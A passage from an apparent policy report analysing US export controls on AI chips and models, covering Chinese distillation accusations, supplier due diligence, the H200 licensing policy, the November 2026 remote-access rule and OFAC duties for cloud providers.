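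Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek later updated both models, so the agencies may have treated several versions as one. Their list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download.

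The agencies also call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. The volume of data is not enough to judge that claim. DeepSeek has said it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 10 billion tokens from American models would be less than a thousandth of the total. But the later stages of training, in which a model learns to reason or write code, need far less data, and the quality of the examples matters more.

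*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, in The Straits Times, describes broader evidence that Reuters found in more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. The documents show that distillation of American models has spread from research into ordinary industry, with Beijing's encouragement. This makes the general accusation more credible but does not prove what any of the six companies did.

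China's Commerce Ministry rejected the advisory as baseless the next day, in a reply translated in the National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry called distillation a neutral method, accused American companies of distilling Chinese models themselves, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The charge of double standards has some merit regarding the technique, but it does not address the complaint about disguised accounts, since nobody needs a disguised account to learn from an open Chinese model.

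### Washington's response in 2026

The White House promised a crackdown in April 2026 (Associated Press, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models*, 2026). In July, American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitment. That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert distillation amounting to theft. By mid-October, the government had not put any of the accused companies on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou.

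Sanctions would probably affect distillation more directly than the Entity List would. A listing would not normally cover a chatbot's answers. OFAC sanctions can prohibit services, so they could make it illegal to sell Moonshot an account. American laboratories already refuse such customers, so sanctions would mainly affect resellers and cloud companies that knowingly supply them.

The recommendations in the September advisory are not legally binding. The agencies advise AI companies to verify identities, share information with one another, and look for accounts that run around the clock or reach their maximum usage at once. They also suggest giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers, or moving them to a weaker model without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Legitimate programs may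 also run all night, so this could hurt honest customers, who cannot correct a mistake they aren't told about. Anthropic's measures seem less risky in this respect. The company now stops users from editing a conversation's history, which makes the model's reasoning harder to extract.

Distillation does not replace chips, because Moonshot still needs a great deal of hardware to train a new model on the answers of American models. The company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

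### What a legal duty can narrow

Closed model weights are the easiest part of this area to regulate because only a few companies hold the most valuable ones. Export licensing alone would not protect them from theft. The 2025 rule addressed this risk by attaching security conditions to weights that companies stored abroad under its licence exception. Protecting weights that never leave the United States would require a separate security law.

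A duty to verify large customers and resellers of hosted models would probably make distillation slower and more expensive, because distillation takes a great many requests. It would do much less to stop a hacker who asks a few questions under a stolen name. BIS might also lack the power to impose such a duty. According to WilmerHale, BIS had asked Congress for clearer authority over remote access to chips, and Congress has not passed the bill. Regulating a model's answers would stretch BIS's existing powers further. OFAC already has authority over services to North Korea, but it depends on providers to find out who their customers are.

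The United States cannot use legal requirements to recall weights that people have already downloaded, or to make a Chinese company stop publishing new ones. Providers also cannot monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer.

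## What chip and server suppliers must do

Chips are easier to withhold than model weights because servers have to be shipped, and the seller can delay shipment until it knows enough about the buyer. US law therefore relies on suppliers to do much of the checking. Suppose a server builder in California receives an order for 50 servers, each with eight Nvidia H200s, from a company it has never dealt with.

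### From order to delivery

The builder first classifies the servers. Moving assembly abroad would not free them from US control. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign-made 3A090 chip subject to the EAR remains so when built into a foreign server.

The builder then finds out who is buying. Checking the name against the Entity List and the sanctions lists identifies only listed buyers who use their own names. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) advises suppliers to ask a new customer for its business licence and to trace its ownership to its ultimate parent. They should also check when the customer was founded, because a company set up after the chip controls began in October 2022 may be a front.

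Ownership can matter for the Entity List too. In September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to some companies owned by listed organisations, then suspended the change in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025). The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, so a supplier should still know the ownership shares.

The supplier should next check what the customer will do with the servers. BIS recommends a signed certificate stating where the customer will install them and whether it will use them, resell them or rent them out. The customer should also promise to follow the EAR and to pass the same terms on to its own buyers. The data centre should confirm in writing that it has enough power, cooling and space. Fifty of these servers draw roughly half a megawatt, so the supplier should ask for an explanation if the buyer lists an ordinary office as the installation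 site. If the data centre rents computing power to Chinese companies, the November 2026 rule requires further checks.

Most of this is advice rather than law, but a supplier that ignored it would struggle to argue later that it could not have known. According to Friling Law's *Semiconductor Export Controls In 2026* (2026), a customer's promise in a certificate documents what the parties expected but cannot make a prohibited transfer legal.

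If the sale needs a licence, the builder applies to BIS and holds the servers until it has an answer. Before shipping, the builder or its freight forwarder files the shipment details electronically with the government and receives a transaction number as proof of filing. BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can see the filing. The builder also puts a destination control statement on the invoice, which warns later holders that US law limits where the goods may go.

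Finally, the builder must keep its records for five years. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) note in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the general record-keeping rules do not cover inventory logs. BIS can compare the invoice, air waybill and warehouse receipt to check whether 50 servers arrived, but these documents can be forged, and they do not show whether the buyer still has the servers a year later.

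### Knowledge and self-blinding

A company that exports without a required licence can face a civil penalty even if it made an honest mistake. Some exports, however, need a licence only if the supplier knows a particular fact, such as that the buyer will pass the goods to a weapons laboratory. Being aware of a high probability counts as knowing, and the law firm Hughes Hubbard saw BIS's May 2025 announcements on AI chips as groundwork for more enforcement on that basis.

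Under BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, a supplier may generally believe what a customer tells it, and has no duty to investigate, if nothing about the order looks odd. Once the supplier sees a red flag, it has to inquire and then weigh all the information again. If the explanation is good enough, it may ship. If not, it should either refuse the order or give the facts to BIS, for instance in a licence application, and wait.

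Many of the red flags on BIS's general list apply to any product. Examples include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, a buyer who offers cash for an expensive item that companies usually finance, and a customer who turns down the normal installation service. In May 2025 BIS added eleven red flags for AI chips, including a delivery address in a private home, a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power, and a customer that will not disclose where its ultimate parent company is headquartered.

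Some of these eleven signs are much more useful than others. One is that the customer received no advanced AI chips before October 2022, which is true of nearly every AI data-centre company founded since then. A sign that most honest buyers also show is weak evidence. A refusal to name the parent company is much stronger evidence, because an honest buyer can easily name it.

A supplier also must not "self-blind" by cutting off information that would normally reach it. BIS's example is a company telling its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing where a product will go. Such a policy does not protect the company, and BIS usually treats it as a reason for a harsher penalty.

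One employee's knowledge can count as the company's. If a salesperson hears that the 50 servers will go on to Shenzhen, the builder may be liable even if its compliance office never finds out. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, a Californian maker of chip-design software and hardware, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million. Employees of its Chinese subsidiary had supplied a military university on the Entity List, using another name for it, and had hidden this from export compliance staff.

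The knowledge standard works best against careless suppliers. A smuggler with a plausible company, a real website and consistent papers may raise no red flags, in which case the seller has no general duty to look further. The November 2026 rule partly reverses this burden for sales to foreign data centres. If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

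### Who is liable after a resale

AI chips often change hands several times. Nvidia sells some directly to users and others to server builders such as Dell and Super Micro or to a few large distributors, which usually supply smaller resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what distributors or resellers do later, unless they know that a reseller intends to divert the chips.

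Suppose the Californian builder sells its 50 servers to a distributor in Germany, which sells them to a German reseller, which ships them to Shenzhen. The reseller has broken US law, even though it is not American, because it reexported the servers without a licence. The distributor is liable if it knew of the plan or ignored a red flag. The builder and Nvidia are probably not liable if they had no sign of it. But a supplier can be liable if insiders took part, as prosecutors alleged in 2026 against three men connected to Super Micro, because a senior employee's knowledge can count as the supplier's.

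This arrangement is fair to suppliers but leaves a gap in enforcement. BIS can fine the German reseller on its own, but a criminal trial usually depends on another country to arrest and extradite the accused. A small reseller can also close and reopen under a new name. Nvidia and Dell are much easier to punish, but they are several sales away from the diversion and often know nothing about it.

A supplier may discover signs of diversion after the sale. BIS warns companies not to service, install or upgrade an item until they have resolved any serious doubt about whether it needed a licence and, if so, had one. If the builder receives a repair request from Shenzhen for a server it sold to Germany, it should find out how the machine got there before helping. The request does not make the original sale illegal, but repairing the server could itself be a violation, and the builder would have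 good reason to question the distributor's next order.

### The January 2026 rule on the H200

Most applications to send advanced AI chips to China face a presumption of denial. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, if the exporter meets a list of conditions. The TPP figures below come from the National Law Review, and the bandwidth figures come from the manufacturers' specifications.

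| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The MI325X is less than half a per cent below the TPP limit, so BIS probably set the limit to fit existing products rather than at a level of computing power it had found to be safe.

The volume condition caps exports of each product to China and Macau at half of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States for use there. Shipments are measured in aggregate TPP, from the product's first American sale to the date of the application. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. The exporter must also show that Chinese orders will not delay American ones or take factory capacity from chips for American users.

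An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test a sample from every shipment, within the country, to confirm that the chips perform as the application describes. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips must travel to the United States before they can go to China. On the same day as the rule, President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on chips that take this route. Baker McKenzie reads the two measures together as carrying out his December 2025 announcement that the government would receive 25% of the revenue from such sales.

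The remaining conditions concern the buyer. The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and its procedures for keeping military and other banned users from accessing the chips remotely. The exporter must also list any remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and North Korea. A buyer that rents out the chips needs BIS's agreement to transfer model weights trained on them to anyone not named in the application.

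BIS can check some of these conditions more easily than others. The sales cap is fairly easy to check, because Nvidia has the figures. The laboratory test shows what a chip can do but not where it will end up. The customer checks depend on a company in China keeping its promises, and American inspectors have little access there. BIS estimated that the new policy would bring in about 100 more applications a year and that filing the form takes 29.7 minutes, which seems very optimistic given how much each application must include.

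### How the H200 policy has worked

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved around ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, as well as several distributors, including Lenovo and Foxconn. Reuters reported that each buyer could purchase up to 75,000 chips but that Nvidia had not yet delivered any (*US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms*, Khaleej Times, 2026). One of its sources said Chinese companies had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. If ten buyers each took their full allowance, they would receive 750,000 chips in total, which the cap permits only if Nvidia has shipped at least 1.5 million H200s to American customers.

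Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. She did not give a reason. The $2.4 billion covers all Hopper-generation chips, including the H200, and Nvidia did not break it down, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

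Beijing has restricted imports of the H200 because it wants Chinese companies to rely less on American technology. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which also draws on Reuters, reports around 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

That quarter's reported sales of $2.4 billion would come to only $4,000 for each of the 600,000 stored chips, but an H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars. Most of the stored chips therefore cannot have been part of those sales, and it is unclear from the reports who owns them.

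American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so under BIS rules a chip in a Hong Kong warehouse has already been exported to China. Moving it to an approved buyer in Shenzhen mainly requires China's permission. So far the Chinese government appears to have limited H200 deliveries more than the American conditions have. A stock of that size is also an obvious target for diversion, and BIS would have reason to ask for regular counts until the chips reach the buyers named in the licences.

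### A Chinese group's subsidiary in Malaysia

Suppose now that the order for 50 servers came from the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese internet group. In early 2026, exporters had some reason to be unsure whether such a sale needed a licence. The headquarters test of November 2023 required one, but the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the main part of that test into a worldwide requirement that BIS had announced it would not enforce. Congress's audit office added to the uncertainty on 12 May 2026 by deciding that this announcement was itself a rule and could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*).

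BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that the headquarters test still applies, so the builder needs a licence for the Malaysian subsidiary's servers. It let "bona fide" data-centre operators keep using the chips they already had, but did not define the term.

The headquarters rule applies to orders of any size. It covers these 400 chips even though their aggregate TPP, about 6.3 million, is roughly half the limit in the November 2026 rule on rented computing power. Since 19 November the builder has also needed a licence because BIS has added Malaysia and four other countries to the chip controls.

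The builder is unlikely to get the licence. The January policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, and it keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese groups' subsidiaries elsewhere. The same group could therefore have a better chance of receiving H200s in Shanghai than in Malaysia. This seems backwards for security, because American officials can probably inspect a Malaysian data centre more easily than a Chinese one. The tariff and the sales cap may explain the difference, since they apply only to direct exports to China.

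A Chinese group that expects a refusal might order through a local company. Holland & Knight quotes BIS as saying that the headquarters rule covers sales "on behalf of" a Chinese group, including those in which the group buys indirectly. BIS maintains that the rule has always covered such sales and urges companies that read it more narrowly to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's related claims about past data-centre deals contestable. BIS has the stronger case on ordinary purchases, because a server that a Malaysian agent buys with a Chinese group's money is plainly for that group. It is hard, though, for a supplier to find out whose money the agent is using.

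### Graphics cards near the North Korean border

A trader in Dandong, the Chinese city across the river from North Korea, might ask a Californian dealer in refurbished electronics for 200 RTX 2070 gaming cards. Together the cards have a TPP of about 191,000, as much as 12 H100s. But BIS does not add up the TPP of the cards in an order when it classifies them, so the chip controls do not stop an ordinary sale for use in China.

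The dealer still has to check the model, because consumer cards are not automatically exempt. Nvidia's RTX 4090 is also a gaming card, but its TPP exceeds 4,800, so selling it to China requires a licence or a licence exception.

The rule that can apply to the order of RTX 2070s is the licence requirement for North Korea. It applies if the dealer knows, in the EAR's broad sense of knowledge, that the trader will take the cards there. An address in Dandong does not establish that by itself, since many people in a large city buy graphics cards for gaming. But if the trader normally sold seafood, offered cash, gave a freight forwarder as the final destination or avoided saying whether the cards would stay in China, the dealer would have to inquire.

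The dealer could ask where the trader sells computer parts, who will buy these cards and why they need a model from 2018. Invoices from a chain of internet cafés in Dandong might be enough. If the trader has no convincing answer, the dealer should refuse the sale, since BIS would almost certainly deny a licence for North Korea.

This protection is much weaker than the one in the Malaysian case, because the builder can look up where a company is headquartered but not what the trader plans to do. The trader could also order ten cards at a time from 20 dealers, none of whom would see anything unusual.

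### Chips that a Chinese company designs itself

A Chinese company that cannot buy an H200 might design its own chip and have a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea make it. The foundry must then work out how powerful the finished chip will be, often from little more than what the customer tells it. Contracts can prevent it from analysing the design file, and another company may do the packaging, which turns one or more pieces of silicon into a finished chip.

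BIS first relied on a red flag for chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. The A100, which barely exceeds the main TPP threshold, has about 54 billion transistors. But BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) acknowledged that smaller chips could also cross the threshold. A customer could order pieces that looked harmless and have another company package them into a more powerful chip.

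The January 2025 rule therefore reversed the burden of proof. According to Wilson Sonsini, foundries and packaging companies must presume that a logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip if it is made with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, or has non-planar transistors. A foundry can easily verify both facts. The presumption covers far more than AI processors, and CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes its reach as broader than the industry expected.

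The foundry could overcome the presumption in three ways. It could show that the US government had approved or authorised the chip's designer. It could package the chip itself and attest that the transistor count was below a limit, normally 30 billion. Or it could rely on a similar attestation from a packaging company on BIS's approved list. A foundry can estimate the count by multiplying the transistor density of its process by the chip's area. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a chip of 300 square millimetres has 30 billion.

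In November 2026 BIS closed the two attestation routes to designers that are located in, or have their ultimate parent in, a country already under the chip controls or one of five newly added countries: Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. According to the South Korean newspaper ETNews, BIS wanted to stop Chinese investors from setting up design companies in Southeast Asia and splitting a chip's transistors to stay below the limit. The newspaper counts 24 approved packaging companies worldwide, including Samsung and five other South Korean firms, which could lose business from small designers.

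BIS also now requires a licence worldwide for advanced data-centre chips whose designer is neither approved nor authorised. The rule will affect some companies with no connection to China. Holland & Knight note that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised, so their production faces immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. BIS (2026) has given designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval, after which applicants may count as authorised for 180 days.

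The tighter rule makes it harder to use a small front company, because a foundry can now check a designer's name against a list instead of relying on a transistor count. The rule still depends on the foundry identifying the designer's real parent company. BIS will also have to process applications quickly to avoid penalizing honest designers for its delays.

### Penalties

For each violation of the EAR, BIS can impose a civil penalty of about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. It can also bar a company from handling American exports. A person who breaks the rules wilfully faces up to 20 years in prison and a criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation.

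The "twice the value" limit matters most for a large supplier. Applied Materials paid that maximum, about $252 million, or two dollars for every dollar of goods it shipped to China through South Korea. Bosch, which had told BIS about its own sales to Huawei, paid 50 cents per dollar. The cases differed in other ways, but the gap in penalties gives a supplier that discovers a mistake a strong reason to report it.

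If each of the 50 servers cost $300,000, the same limit would be about $30 million. The cost and the publicity would hurt a listed company. A reseller with no assets would not pay, but an Entity List entry could still cut it off from honest suppliers until it began trading under a new name.

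## What cloud providers and data-centre operators must do

A Chinese group that cannot buy 50 servers for its Malaysian subsidiary might instead rent them from a company that owns them lawfully. The group sends its data and programs to the data centre over a network and gets the results back the same way. Because the owner keeps the chips, such deals fell outside American export law for many years.

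### Why renting was not an export

BIS's guidance had treated rented computing power as a service outside the EAR for nearly twenty years, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. This mattered little while most cloud customers ran websites and databases, but much more once BIS had stopped most sales of advanced chips to China. National Law Review (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers. Tang and Tran call cloud access a "path of least resistance" for organisations that cannot get the chips themselves.

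The November 2026 rule on remote access ended this arrangement for large customers. It is an interim final rule, so it has bound companies since 19 November even though the public can comment until 19 January 2027. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on physical shipments.

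### The threshold of 12 million TPP

Section 744.24, which the rule added to the EAR, regulates the chips rather than the rental contract. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, companies covered by the headquarters test access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The section applies in every foreign country, including to data centres that American companies run. No licence exceptions are available, and BIS decides applications case by case.

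National Law Review has worked out how much hardware it takes to cross the threshold.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 rack (72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| GB300 rack (72 B300s) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The 758 H100s would fill 95 servers and draw roughly one megawatt. In May 2025 BIS advised suppliers to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts, so the new threshold covers much smaller customers. The threshold is also less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive in a year without a licence.

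Because the threshold is fixed, customers can rent fewer chips of each new generation before reaching it. This limit can tighten even when a new chip is no faster for training. The B300 has a higher TPP than the B200 only because it is faster at 4-bit arithmetic, which is useful mainly for running finished models. The two chips are about equally fast for training at 16 bits, yet a customer can rent a third fewer B300s than B200s.

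The threshold limits how many chips a customer can use at once, but not how long they can use them. DeepSeek reported that the main training run of its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same computing speed but slower links between chips. A customer with 750 H100s, just under the threshold, could use that many chip-hours in about five months. V3 dates from December 2024, and the best models now need far more computing. The threshold therefore makes it harder to train a leading model, but a customer who stays under it can still train a useful one.

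### Which sites and customers count

Suppose an operator in Japan owns 2,000 H100s at two sites and rents 600 of them to a Chinese internet company. The rented chips total about 9.5 million TPP, so section 744.24 requires no licence. If the company wants 200 more, the total rises to about 12.7 million and the operator needs a licence before providing them.

Placing the extra 200 at the other site would not help if the two are "linked data centers". Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers sites whose network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single unit, and a digital link is enough to meet it. An operator with many sites therefore has to know how its network distributes work as well as where its chips are.

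If the operator rents 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies, neither reaches the threshold alone, but together they exceed it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says the rule does not clearly resolve whether to count separate customers together. The threshold refers to access for "companies" in the plural, so counting them together would be safer.

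Data centres that are not linked do not have to combine their figures, so a Chinese company can stay below the threshold at each of several providers. This would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. A finished model is much easier to run this way, because each server can answer users by itself. The research company SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to do more of their training in China and to run models overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

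Access through an intermediary also counts. If a Singaporean start-up rents 800 H100s in Japan and uses them to train a model for a company in Beijing, the computing is "for" the Beijing company. The rule's preamble, as quoted by Holland & Knight, also covers a customer that participates in such training or provides models to a D:5 company. Read literally, this could include a German firm that rents 1,000 H100s and sells a few subscriptions to Chinese businesses. A more sensible reading would count only the share of computing that serves those businesses, but the operator would still have to ask the firm how large that share is.

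### What an operator has to find out

The data centre does most of the work, because the chip supplier cannot see who rents the machines. To show that it had no knowledge of a forbidden use, the supplier must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers. These checks must cover whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly. BIS included control as well as ownership so that a Chinese group could not escape the rule by spinning off a subsidiary.

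BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use if the data centre does not answer. Steptoe read the presumption as also applying when a customer will not tell the data centre who is using the computing power. Nvidia's distributors may therefore refuse to sell to a Japanese operator that values its customers' privacy.

The supplier should keep records of the checks. If it ships chips that don't need a licence, it must also tell the recipient that a later change to a restricted use will require BIS's permission, according to National Law Review. An operator that has received this warning cannot easily claim it didn't know the rule when a Chinese customer later asks for more capacity.

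The duty continues after delivery because the EAR count a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country as an in-country transfer, even if the item stays where it is. When the Japanese operator lets the Chinese company use 800 H100s instead of 600, it "transfers" the chips by changing their use. The rule applies to whoever holds the chips at that point, including an operator that bought them second-hand and had no part in importing them.

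A company that never holds the chips can also be liable. In January 2026 the German engineering company Exyte agreed to pay $1.5 million for "causing" 13 violations, according to Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Imposes Administrative Penalty On German Company*. Its Chinese affiliate had hired a distributor to deliver ordinary industrial parts from Chinese suppliers to a chipmaker on the Entity List. By the same reasoning, BIS might pursue a broker who arranges a large rental between a Chinese customer and a data centre, though it has not yet brought such a case under the new rule.

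An operator has to keep a running total of the TPP available to covered customers and keep it from passing 12 million. Many existing contracts do not give the operator the right to ask who its customers' own customers are. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expect operators to renegotiate those contracts, and their customers may need to amend their own contracts in turn. A customer's written promise is easy to obtain but hard to check, and verifying what rented chips do requires other methods, such as audits of how the operator has allocated its machines.

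### Existing customers and the February deadline

The rule covers existing contracts. A data centre that already provided a "significant volume" of computing to covered companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The 90-day period applies only to these existing services, although Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reported that all the new requirements would take effect after 90 days.

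The operator must have the licence in hand by the deadline, and applying by then is not enough. An operator that applies in December could lose a major customer because BIS is slow. The rule also does not define "significant volume". A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests that the term probably includes anything over 12 million TPP, which seems the natural reading.

The threat is unusual. The rule mentions future restrictions, rather than a fine, for operators that continue without a licence, and WilmerHale note that the rule does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift. For an operator that plans to buy new chips every year or two, losing access to them could hurt more than a fine, though an operator that is leaving the business has less to fear.

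### The exception for recommender systems

Chinese online retailers and social media companies use AI chips to decide which products or videos to show each user. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided that these recommendation systems do not pose the same threat to national security as other AI systems, so a data centre can provide computing for them above the threshold without a licence. The supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS.

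The exception covers only systems designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. A&O Shearman point out that it excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software. An online shop could use rented chips to choose which shoes to show a customer, but not to write the product descriptions.

The word "exclusively" will be hard to enforce, because the same H100 can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. The operator can see which customer is using the chip and how much power it draws, but usually not which program is running. BIS could have required some evidence of use as a condition of the exception, because a report that the supplier files at the outset does little to reveal a change six months later.

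### The 50 percent test and the past

BIS also applies the headquarters test in section 744.23 to data centres. The test covers chips supplied "for" a company from a D:5 country or Macau. In the preamble to the November 2026 rule, BIS states that this has always included chips for a data centre whose "exclusive or primary" remote user is such a company. BIS defines a primary user as one with more than half of the data centre's total computing.

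This test can apply well below the 12 million threshold. If a small data centre has 500 H100s and a Chinese company uses 300 of them, the company has access to only about 4.7 million TPP. But it uses 60% of the capacity, so on BIS's reading the supplier needed a licence. By contrast, if the Japanese operator with 2,000 chips rents 800 to a Chinese company, that exceeds the threshold but is only 40% of its capacity.

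Nvidia had apparently anticipated such a test. Tom's Hardware reported that earlier in November it told data-centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. A share of business can differ from a share of computing, because customers may pay different prices. "Total compute" could also mean either the chips installed or the hours customers use. Steptoe also asks whether BIS would object to a bare-metal rental, in which one customer has a whole server to itself. BIS's wording refers to the data centre's capacity, but a Chinese customer renting this way would plainly be the exclusive user of that server.

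The dispute is mainly about deals made before November 2026. If BIS is right, a company that sold chips in 2024 to a data centre built for one Chinese tenant may have broken the law without realising it. BIS advises such companies to report themselves. Reporting usually lowers the penalty, but it makes it harder to argue later that BIS has misread its own rule.

BIS can point to the word "for", which must mean something beyond "to". But few people appear to have read it this way in 2023. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), a law-firm summary from the day BIS released the rules, described the related test for foreign-made chips as a way to stop companies from obtaining them through foreign subsidiaries and branches, and did not connect the test with renting. When BIS issued the rules, it also asked the public how it might deal with Chinese customers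 of cloud services, an odd question if it had just banned the largest rentals. Its guidance also still placed computing services outside the EAR.

BIS's argument seems strongest for a data centre that bought its chips only after a Chinese company had agreed to take all the capacity, since it effectively bought them for that company. The argument is much weaker for an ordinary cloud provider whose Chinese customers' share happened to grow past 50%. American courts generally expect an agency to give fair notice of a rule's meaning before it punishes anyone, and National Law Review expresses open disbelief at the claim that the ban has existed since 2023.

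### A North Korean front company with eight H100s

North Korea is also in Country Group D:5, so the rule covers North Korean customers in principle. Suppose a state agency in Pyongyang secretly owns a company in Singapore, which rents one server with eight H100s from the Japanese operator. Its share of the threshold is tiny:

8 × 15,832 = 126,656 TPP

126,656 ÷ 12,000,000 ≈ 1.1%

The company could rent 93 more such servers without crossing the threshold. The server would count only if the operator was already close to the limit and had to add up its customers' use. For example, if Chinese companies were already using 750 H100s, the server's eight would bring the total to 758, just over the 12 million limit. The 50 percent test would not apply either, unless BIS decided to use it for single servers.

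Eight H100s would be a large improvement on the hardware that North Korean scientists name in their papers. Their combined TPP equals that of about 130 RTX 2070s or 370 P100s. Their combined 640 gigabytes of memory could hold a model with a trillion parameters at 4 bits each. They could run a strong open model for a team of hackers or adapt a smaller one to a military task, but they could not train a leading model, because the 10²⁶ operations needed would take them about 1,000 years.

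BIS chose a threshold suited to the training of large models, the danger it associates with China. A threshold low enough to stop this North Korean company would require every data centre to investigate customers who rent a single server, which would be a heavy burden to impose only because of North Korea.

### What OFAC requires of American and foreign providers

An American cloud provider may not sell North Korea any computing time, or approve or help with such a sale by a foreign subsidiary. If the provider discovers that the North Korean government owns a customer, it must stop the service, freeze any deposit or prepaid balance, and report the frozen property to OFAC within ten business days.

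OFAC does not tell cloud providers how to check their customers, but it can penalise them for honest mistakes. In 2023 Microsoft agreed to pay OFAC almost $3 million over software and services that reached blocked persons and people in embargoed places, including Cuba, Iran and Syria. Microsoft had sold partly through resellers and often did not know who the final customers were. A cloud provider that sells computing time through resellers has the same problem.

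Name checks and blocks on North Korean internet addresses would not stop the Singaporean company, because its name is on no list and its staff could log in from China. A provider would get better evidence from the company's ownership records, a video call with its director, the source of its payments and where its users log in. Cloud providers often make new customers apply before renting large AI servers, which would be a natural time for these checks. The checks would not help if a North Korean IT worker used an honest employer's account.

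The Japanese operator is not a US person, so the ban does not bind it directly, but it still runs several risks. If the customer pays in dollars, the money will probably pass through an American bank, and OFAC can penalise a foreign company for causing that bank to break the law. British American Tobacco paid OFAC more than $500 million in 2023 in such a case, over cigarette sales to North Korea. The Treasury can also sanction a foreign company for a significant export of services to North Korea, although renting out one server would not be an obvious target.

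Japan must also enforce the UN asset freeze, which could make the rental illegal if the agency behind the company is on the UN blacklist. A foreign provider that takes payment in cryptocurrency, has no American business and operates in a country with weak enforcement faces little risk of punishment under any of these rules, so North Korea would have good reason to look for one.

### Data centres in the United States

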